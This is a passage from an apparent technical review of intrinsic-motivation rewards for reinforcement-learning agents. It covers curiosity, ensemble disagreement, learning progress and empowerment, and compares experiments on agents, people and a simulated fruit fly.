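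The reward does not depend on what happens next, so the agent can compute it before acting. It can also calculate how a small change in the action would change the reward, and use this to adjust its policy directly instead of by trial and error. Pathak and colleagues used this method to train a real robot arm with three objects on a table. After 700 interactions, 67% of the robot's actions touched an object it had never seen before, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent trained on prediction error. However, the prediction-error agent learned by trial and error. In simulation, this difference in training method alone changed the speed of learning about tenfold, so the robot experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from disagreement.

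Agreement is also imperfect evidence of accuracy, because five networks of the same design may generalize from the same data in the same wrong way. If all five were trained only on records in which the lamp switch did nothing, they may all predict that it will do nothing in a room where nobody has tried it, and the agent then has no reason to press it.

### Looking for disagreement in a world model

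An agent that rewards itself only after seeing something learns to return to places that used to be new. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, instead have their agent, Plan2Explore, look for novelty before it acts. A world model compresses camera images into a short internal state and predicts how that state will change. The agent repeats four steps:

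1. Train the world model on all the images and actions recorded so far.
2. Train five small networks to forecast the features of the next image from the internal state and the action.
3. Train the exploration policy on imagined sequences inside the world model, with the networks' disagreement as the reward.
4. Follow the policy in the real environment and add the results to the record.

Step 3 uses no new experience, so the policy can adapt to the current disagreement before the agent moves.

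Sekar and colleagues derive the reward from expected information gain, which is total uncertainty minus noise. They treat the five networks as equally likely hypotheses, each forecasting a normal distribution with the same fixed spread. The noise term is then constant, so only the total uncertainty is left to maximise. Total uncertainty has no convenient formula, but it is largest when the five forecasts are far apart, so they use the variance of the forecasts instead.

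The approximation is rough when disagreement is large, because an observation can provide at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of information about which of five hypotheses is right, while the variance can grow without limit. Because the spread is fixed, the networks can learn the average result of an action but not how much the result varies.

The tests used 20 control tasks with simulated bodies. After exploring without a reward, the agent received a task's reward function and trained a policy for it entirely inside the world model. It performed nearly as well as Dreamer, an agent that uses the same kind of world model but received the task's rewards throughout. It did better than Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop. It also outperformed a version that planned only one step beyond recorded states.

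The experiment most relevant to unknown dynamics used a running robot called Cheetah. A Dreamer agent that had collected its data while learning to run forwards could not use its model to run backwards or to flip in either direction. Plan2Explore did well at all four tasks. An agent with a single goal may learn the dynamics only of the situations it encounters while pursuing that goal.

World models still provide curiosity rewards in robotics research. The agent in *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses one to help choose experiences that will improve a robot's vision. The main measure of success is how well the vision model reconstructs images from a separate test set.

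### Learning progress with two networks

Rewarding improvement in prediction was the original solution to noise, but the 2017 ICM paper reported no known computationally feasible way to measure it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes one called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which closely resembles Schmidhuber's 1991 design with a confidence module.

A dynamics model forecasts the next image and updates at fixed intervals. A second network, the error model, learns from a queue of recent errors how large the dynamics model's error was before its latest update. The reward is the difference on a logarithmic scale:

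$$r_t = g(s_{t-1},a_t) - \log \text{MSE}_t$$

$g$ is the error model's estimate of the old error in this situation, and $\text{MSE}_t$ is the current model's mean squared error. On a noisy television, both terms soon have the same average, so the reward fluctuates around zero. An agent could instead store the old model and rerun it, but Hou and colleagues argue that the resulting reward could be negative even when the agent had learned something.

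They prove that an idealised version of the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, assuming independent Gaussian noise and a simplified likelihood. They also prove that this idealised reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, if different errors imply different likelihoods. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which claims more than the theorem supports, because a lower bound allows the less informative of two actions to earn the larger reward. The proof also averages the old error over possible parameters, while the error model averages over recorded errors.

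The experiments are more persuasive. In one, an agent drove a car in a valley with external rewards at only three randomly chosen places. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the reading with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that agents visited during training, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
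|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of an ensemble | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Distance in time from earlier states (ETD) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |

With noise, performance collapsed for agents rewarded by prediction error, as the theory suggests. LPM lost the least, but its lead over disagreement was small compared with the variation between its runs, and without noise it was well behind. RND also lost performance, despite its fixed random target.

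LPM reached 1,434 of the 2,176 places in a three-room maze when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing still replaced the view with a random photograph. It outperformed the other methods in both cases, but ETD was slightly ahead in the plain maze. These results suggest that learning progress is a good choice when the designer expects noise, but less so when the world is nearly deterministic.

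### Seeking futures that are hard to predict

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, do without a forecast of the next observation. Their method, C-TeC, trains two encoders on the agent's record. One turns a state and action into a vector, $\phi(s,a)$, and the other does the same for a later state, $\psi(s_+)$, from a random number of steps ahead. Training brings the vectors closer when the later state really did follow and pushes them apart when it came from elsewhere in the record. The reward is the remaining distance:

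$$r = \lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(s_+) \rVert$$

It is high when the agent ends up somewhere that its encoders considered an unlikely sequel.

If the encoders were perfect, the average reward for a state and action would be, up to scale,

$$-D\bigl(p(S_+ \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(S_+)\bigr)$$

where both distributions come from the agent's record. Suppose the record contains 16 rooms, all visited equally often. A hall from which the agent later turns up in any of them with equal probability scores 0 bits, the maximum. A passage that leads to four of them scores −2 bits, and one that always leads to the same room scores −4. Averaged over the agent's behaviour, this is the mutual information between present and future with a minus sign, so the drive is close to the opposite of predictive information.

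The agent explored widely in simulated robot environments. Each run lasted 500 million steps. The baseline in the table is an older method that uses the prediction error of a learned dynamics model as its reward.

| Environment | What counts | C-TeC | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Positions of the body | 2,500 | 849 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | Positions of the body | 230 | 31 |
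| Arm with a cube and two bins | Positions of the cube | 135,000 | 35,000 |

The humanoid learned to jump over the maze wall, which it did not learn to do with any of the other methods. Compared with ETD, the method performed about equally well for the four-legged robot, better for the humanoid, worse for the arm, and clearly better in the survival game Crafter.

Mohamed and colleagues also placed a patch of random colours in a large grid, and the agent still visited every cell. The current colours don't help identify which state came later, so the encoders learn to ignore them. However, the formula can still reward randomness that moves the agent. For example, a trapdoor that dropped the agent into a random room would get the highest possible score, no matter how well the agent knew the odds.

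The formula does not fully explain the results. When Mohamed and colleagues replaced the two encoders with a single network that compares states directly, the agent explored poorly, even though that network should be able to represent the same quantity. They conclude that the form of the representation matters. In a small tree-shaped environment, the agent stayed at a fork from which it could reach several different places. This looks more like a preference for keeping options open than for learning, and unlike most curiosity rewards, the reward for it need not fade as the agent gains experience.

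### What theory can guarantee

None of these agents comes with a proof that it will learn its environment. Such proofs exist for simpler settings. Chi Jin and colleagues introduced one, reward-free exploration, in 2020. An agent explores a finite environment without a reward, and somebody then reveals a reward function, for which the agent must find a good policy using only its record. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, their algorithm needs a number of episodes that, for small $\varepsilon$ and apart from logarithmic factors, grows as

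$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For each state, one algorithm learns a policy that reaches it as often as possible, giving up on states that no policy is likely to reach. It collects data with all of these policies. With high probability, the agent can then use the data to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total reward for every reward function at once.

The factor $S^2A$ is the number of entries in the table of transition probabilities, which is 1,600 for the corridor with its 20 states and four commands. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this factor. In 2021 Pierre Ménard and colleagues reduced $H^5$ to $H^3$, which is 100 times smaller when episodes last ten steps. Their agent uses a bonus that shrinks as $1/n$, the same rate as information gain, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried an action.

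The guarantee ensures that any remaining errors in the model are too small, or concern states too hard to reach, to spoil a plan. It also requires the agent to observe which state it is in. With images, the bound is useless in practice because it treats each possible frame as a separate state with nothing in common with the rest. The ICM agent's grey frames have 42 by 42 pixels, so with 256 shades there are about $10^{4248}$ possible frames.

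For continuous states, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues proposed optimistic active exploration, or OPAX, in 2023. The agent's model gives each forecast a margin of error, $\sigma(s,a)$. For one state variable, the information that an observation should provide is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\sigma(s,a)^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\right)$$

which is 0.5 bits when the margin equals the noise and about 0.007 bits when it is a tenth of the noise. The agent plans for the largest total over an episode. It is optimistic in that it considers all the dynamics within its margins of error and plans with whichever would let it learn the most. An agent that trusted its best single estimate might wrongly conclude that it could not reach an informative region.

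Sukhija and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics are smooth enough, the model's uncertainty shrinks towards zero along every path an available policy could take. The model therefore becomes accurate wherever the agent can go. But the proof assumes that the designer knows how smooth the dynamics are, that the true dynamics always lie within the model's margins of error, and that the agent can solve its planning problem.

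Deep networks do not meet these conditions. The disagreement among five networks resembles $\sigma$, but no theorem guarantees that the true dynamics lie within that margin. If the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the margin is near zero where the agent should explore. Their features may also shift during training, and gradient descent may miss the best policy. Plan2Explore works much like OPAX without the optimism, but only testing can show whether it has learned the dynamics of its environment.

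## Experiments that compare the drives in learning agents

In many comparisons so far, agents with different drives also had different learners. Some studies give every agent the same learner, body and environment, and change only the reward.

### Ice, lava and a table of counts

Mantiuk and colleagues ran this kind of experiment twice in their grid with ice and lava. In one version the agent kept a table of transition counts, and in the other it learned a world model from images. Both agents could turn left, turn right or move forward. They started in a corner, with a bottleneck of walls and lava between them and a larger area. They could reach that area by a shortcut over the ice or by a longer but reliable route.

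The agents with tables had 10,000 steps and five runs for each drive. The agent rewarded for information gain found the most states but died often in the lava. The empowerment agent never left its starting state. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there, and made more discoveries per death than the information-gain agent.

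Mantiuk and colleagues computed empowerment over a single action. In an ordinary cell, the three actions have three different results, even in front of a wall, because a blocked "forward" leaves the agent as it was while the turns change its direction. Once the model is accurate, every ordinary cell therefore has an empowerment of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Empowerment then gives the agent no reason to prefer one ordinary cell to another and can only steer it away from ice and lava, so the exploration in the combined reward comes from information gain.

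### What a learned world model changes

The second agent, DreamerV3, compresses images into a discrete code and predicts how the code will change. It ran for a million steps and computed every reward from its codes instead of from grid coordinates. Using the codes affected each drive differently.

Novelty, which rewards rarely visited states, became easier to satisfy because parts of the code kept changing as the model trained, so familiar situations could count as new. The novelty agent had the least varied observations and actions of all the agents.

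Empowerment did somewhat better than before, as the agent explored its whole starting room but still did not pass the bottleneck. This is probably because a neural network generalises. If turning works in one cell, the network predicts that it will work in the next, whereas with a table every untried cell counts as uncontrollable.

Information gain did badly where walls or balls moved at random, and the agent stayed near its starting corner watching them. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that information gain often confuses ignorance with noise in practice, contrary to theory. But their DreamerV3 agent did not use the quantity that the theory is about. Its reward was

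$$D\bigl(q(z' \mid z,a,o')\,\|\,q(z' \mid z,a)\bigr)$$

where $z$ is the present code, $a$ the action, $z'$ the next code and $o'$ the new image. This measures how much the image tells the agent about the hidden state, not how much it tells the agent about the dynamics. Suppose a wall moves left or right with equal probability and the model knows this perfectly. Before the image arrives, each position has probability 1/2, and afterwards one has probability 1. The reward is 1 bit every time, however long the agent watches. Theory therefore predicts the fixation.

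Mantiuk and colleagues also trained the DreamerV3 agents without external rewards in four kinds of grid, each either harmful or harmless and either deterministic or random. They then tested the agents in new grids of the same kinds, with only an external reward. Novelty and information gain prepared agents better for the deterministic grids, and empowerment prepared them better for the random ones. In deterministic grids, the empowerment agent settled in a "comfort zone" far from obstacles. In random grids, no place stayed safe, so it kept moving to preserve its options and saw more of the grid. Adding or multiplying information gain and empowerment generally worked at least as well as using either drive alone, though the benefit was smaller than with the table.

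### Six drives, one Bayesian learner

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues varied the environment much more systematically in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025). Their agents see their exact state, estimate transition probabilities by counting, plan with those estimates and choose actions by softmax. The six drives were novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle, and a reward for reaching states that are hard to reach from elsewhere.

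Each environment had 100 states, including four rooms of 16 states joined by corridors. Gruaz and colleagues generated 50 environments in each of five classes and ran every agent for 2,000 steps. They measured the share of states the agent had not visited, the error in its estimated transition probabilities, and how unevenly it had spread its visits.

Information gain and surprise usually did best on the first two measures, and novelty on the third. The ranking changed with the layout, however.

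| Feature of the environment | Effect on the drives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many one-way links into one room | Novelty discovers states fastest | Agents seeking surprise or information gain try every action, and many actions lead back to that room |
| Many one-way links out of one room | Surprise and information gain build better models than novelty | The agent has to return to the room often to try all its exits, which novelty discourages |
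| One room with random movements | Surprise and maximum occupancy spread visits poorly | Both drives keep the agent in the random room |
| Branching paths instead of a single line | Novelty drops from among the best to among the worst at discovery and model accuracy | The agent may prefer a rarely seen state to an untried action, and so miss whole branches |

Empowerment did poorly everywhere. Gruaz and colleagues call their version "naive" because the agent computes it from estimated probabilities, and they explain that unknown regions look uncontrollable. Their prior spreads one imaginary observation evenly over all 100 states. In a state with two reliable actions that lead to different places, the true empowerment is 1 bit, but the agent calculates 0 bits before it has tried either action. After trying each once, it gives each observed outcome a probability of only 0.505 and calculates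 about 0.47 bits. The estimate rises with practice, so the agent is drawn to places where it has already practised.

This is the same averaging error as in the button box. These agents planned with their current estimates, so the result does not cover an empowerment-driven agent that anticipates what it will learn from its actions.

In a further 135 classes of environment, information gain was the best single drive on average for discovery and model accuracy, and novelty was the best for visiting states evenly. An equal mixture of the two came close to the best agent on all three measures and also collected external rewards well. This is strong evidence for the mixture in small worlds where the agent sees its state. But nothing in these environments could kill an agent, so the caution that empowerment added on the ice could not have helped.

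### From curiosity to empowerment in 2021

An older experiment produced results more favorable to empowerment. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether empowerment could cause exploration at all. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) took a curious agent and changed its reward in steps.

1. The curious agent compresses each sensor reading with a variational autoencoder and receives the loss, which is large for unfamiliar readings, as its reward.
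2. The network is changed to predict the next reading instead of reconstructing the present one.
3. A second network makes the same prediction but also receives the action. The new reward is the first network's loss minus the second's.

If the action affects what comes next, the network that receives the action as input should predict better than the one that doesn't. The reward therefore roughly tracks the mutual information between the action and the next reading under the agent's current policy, which measures the control the agent exercises rather than its capacity for control. Massari and colleagues also give a formal derivation, but it appears to assume that training raises the loss, when training lowers it. With the sign corrected, the same steps would imply that the reward falls as the action's influence grows, so the informal argument is better.

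Both agents also received an external reward for finishing the task. The table gives the average number of steps, over ten runs, before an agent first succeeded in eight consecutive episodes. A run in which the agent never did so counts as ten million steps.

| Task | No intrinsic reward | Curious | Empowerment-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
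| Fetch a key and reach a ball behind a locked door | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The curious agent was clearly faster in the first task and the empowerment-like agent in the third. The differences in the second were not statistically significant. Massari and colleagues tuned the networks by hand for each task, and in the third they weighted the intrinsic reward one-eighth as heavily in the empowerment-like agent as in the curious one, so the agents differed in more than their drives. The experiment makes it plausible that an empowerment-like bonus can help an agent that also has a goal, but it does not test the bonus alone.

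### Describing people is a different test

All these experiments test whether a drive leads an agent to gather useful data. Comparisons with people and animals test whether the drive describes their behavior, and a drive can pass one test but fail the other.

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people moved through a network of 61 images by choosing one of three disks under each image. Fifty of the images formed a region where most choices led to a random other image, much like a noisy television. Participants had to find one of three goals five times. The goals were worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each participant could find only one of them, and its value differed between participants.

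The 57 people in the analysis kept returning to the random region. Those who had found only the 2-franc goal searched for just as long in later episodes as in earlier ones, and even some who had found the best goal kept exploring. Being lost does not fully explain this, because 30 of the 57 could afterwards reconstruct the whole path from the traps to the last image before the goal. A model that seeks novelty reproduced this behaviour, whereas an ideal agent seeking information gain would have stopped seeking out the region. Novelty-seeking therefore describes these people better, although it led them to spend time where there was little left to learn.

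In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found a larger role for learning. Their participants moved freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences. They stayed longer where they were making more progress, and chose the next environment based partly on expected progress and partly on novelty. The two findings are compatible, because there is more learning progress to pursue where all the sequences can be learned than in a region that is mostly random.

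### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with agents. The 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older played the survival game Crafter for up to 20 minutes without being told of any goal or score. The agents trained for a million steps, with 13 runs for each reward. One agent, NovelD, was rewarded for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, and another, APT, for varied states. A third received an external reward for the game's achievements and for staying healthy.

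Adults explored best. Among the agents, the one with the external reward beat both intrinsically motivated ones on most scores. The agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar results. Prior knowledge could explain much of this gap, since most participants had played video games before, and 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, which Crafter resembles.

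Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities from each player's record of play: the entropy of the states visited, information gain and empowerment. People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain was not consistently linked to achievements. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily, so they suggest that agents should seek variety first and control later.

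The way the measures were calculated probably explains part of this result. A state consisted of the object in front of the player, the player's inventory, and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. Many achievements require collecting or making something new, which creates new states. Total empowerment was the sum over all states, so it tends to grow with every new state in which the player learns what some actions do. Information gain was an average per action, based on the logarithm of how often the player had tried each action in each state. Ten different actions tried once each score 0.69 per action, while one action repeated ten times scores 0.24. Repeatedly mining the same material to make a tool therefore lowers the average.

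The correlations also do not establish that people were seeking empowerment, since skilled players may gain control while pursuing other aims. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who voiced goals more often unlocked more achievements. The sample is tiny, but the finding suggests a role for goals that none of the three measures represents. No agent in the study trained on empowerment, so the results do not show that such training would close the gap between agents and people.

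### Choosing a machine to work with or to play with

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), Yiu, Allen and colleagues separated control from variety in a simpler setting. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. One always made a star of the same size, whichever slot the original star went into. Another made a large, medium or small star depending on the size of the slot. The third made the three sizes at random.

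Yiu and colleagues call these three machines "controllable", "controllable and variable", and "variable". By the formula for empowerment, only the "controllable and variable" machine gives any control over size. Its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The other two have an empowerment of 0 because the choice of slot doesn't affect the size.

| Choice | Children choosing the controllable and variable machine (%) | Adults choosing it (%) |
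|---|---|---|
| To make an extra-small star, using a new slot | 46 | 81 |
| To keep for work, making new things | 49 | 75 |
| To keep for play | 31 | 59 |

(The first row counts only people who also chose the correct slot.)

In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine controlled size while brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. To make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the machine that controlled size. The figures for brightness were similar. Even young children can evidently tell which feature of an outcome they control.

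The study is good evidence that people recognise control and use it, but weak evidence that children are motivated by it. Anyone who has to make a large hat should choose a machine that makes large hats reliably, whether or not they want control for its own sake. The question about play comes closest to testing for an intrinsic drive, and the children divided almost evenly among the three machines when they answered it. Adults still preferred the machine with the most empowerment, but both groups moved towards the random machine when the purpose changed from work to play.

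### Twenty drives in the body of a fly

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. They trained 20 agents, each with a different intrinsic reward, in the same simulated fruit-fly body. Every tenth of a second, an agent chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning or grooming. Each drive had one training run of 50 million choices in arenas with obstacles and smells.

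The test copied an experiment on nine real flies, which walked on a ball in darkness with their heads fixed. Kutscher and colleagues counted left and right turns. They also measured how well a simple classifier could predict the direction of a turn from either brain (or network) activity or the ball's movement 15 to 8 seconds earlier. Guessing at random would be correct 50% of the time.

| | Left turns | Right turns | Predicted from internal activity (%) | Predicted from movement (%) |
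|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| Never Give Up | 76 | 121 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Forward empowerment | 10,212 | 4 | 50.0 | 34.1 |
| Potential empowerment | 63 | 4,850 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| Empowerment gain | 0 | 134,808 | – | – |
| Process empowerment | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction, which rules them out as models of a fly. DIAYN, which learns distinguishable skills, matched the flies best overall. Its skills also differed in turning preference about as much as individual flies did. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow one fairly fixed strategy, while the population covers many. Never Give Up, a curiosity method that rewards states unlike those earlier in the episode, matched the flies' brain signal but hardly turned.

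DIAYN's prediction score may be high simply because the classifier could identify which skill the agent was using. The agent kept one skill for a whole 30-minute test, and its network received the skill's code throughout. If one skill mostly turns left and another mostly right, identifying the skill is enough to predict most turns. The raw readings from the simulated body gave 79.1%, so the network's internal activity added only three percentage points. The same problem affects the flies, since one of them made 543 right turns and 27 left. But a fixed skill does not guarantee a high score, because another skill-learning method with the same schedule had a much narrower range of turning preferences and scored only 52.7%.

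Each drive had only one run, so some of the ranking may be luck. The agents had also trained with sight and smell, then had to act without either. Kutscher and colleagues did not measure how well the agents learned their environment, so DIAYN's good match to a fly does not show that it is a good way to gather data.

### Why the rankings disagree

Across the simulations, one-step empowerment calculated from a table leads to poor exploration, and mixing drives is often safer than relying on one. Results conflict on whether information gain draws agents to noise, whether novelty makes them explore well, and whether empowerment helps, partly because studies use the same name for different quantities.

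| Study | "Information gain" or curiosity | "Empowerment" |
|---|---|---|
| Mantiuk and colleagues, table | Expected change in predicted transitions | Capacity of one action, from counts |
| Mantiuk and colleagues, DreamerV3 | What an image reveals about the hidden state | Information from one random action |
| Gruaz and colleagues | Change in estimated transitions | Capacity of one action, from counts |
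| Massari and colleagues | Difficulty of compressing a reading | How much one action improves a prediction |
| Lidayan and colleagues | Logarithm of counts, averaged | Capacity of one action, summed over states |

The definitions explain the dispute about noise well. Gruaz and colleagues' agents updated transition counts, so their reward for watching randomness faded, while the DreamerV3 agent's reward did not. Variants of empowerment can also produce very different behavior, even with the same body and learner. In the fly experiment, the four agents made 0, 18, 38 and 499 turns per minute.

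The environment matters too, and the evidence for this is more direct. When Gruaz and colleagues changed only the layout from a line to a branching tree, novelty went from one of the best drives to one of the worst. Massari and colleagues used tasks with doors and keys, where actions have conspicuous effects. This may have favoured their empowerment-like reward. Danger and randomness also favour it, provided the agent has already learned where they are.

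These studies all used a horizon of one action for empowerment, so differences in horizon cannot explain why their results disagree. The short horizon may explain why empowerment so often had little effect. For the simulated fly, one action lasted a tenth of a second, while a DIAYN skill lasted five seconds in training. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, where skills lasted hundreds of steps, agents crossed an arena to reach places with more options. But two other skill-learning methods in the fly experiment also used five-second skills and matched the flies badly, so a longer horizon is not enough on its own. None of these experiments lengthened the horizon of an empowerment-driven agent while keeping everything else the same.
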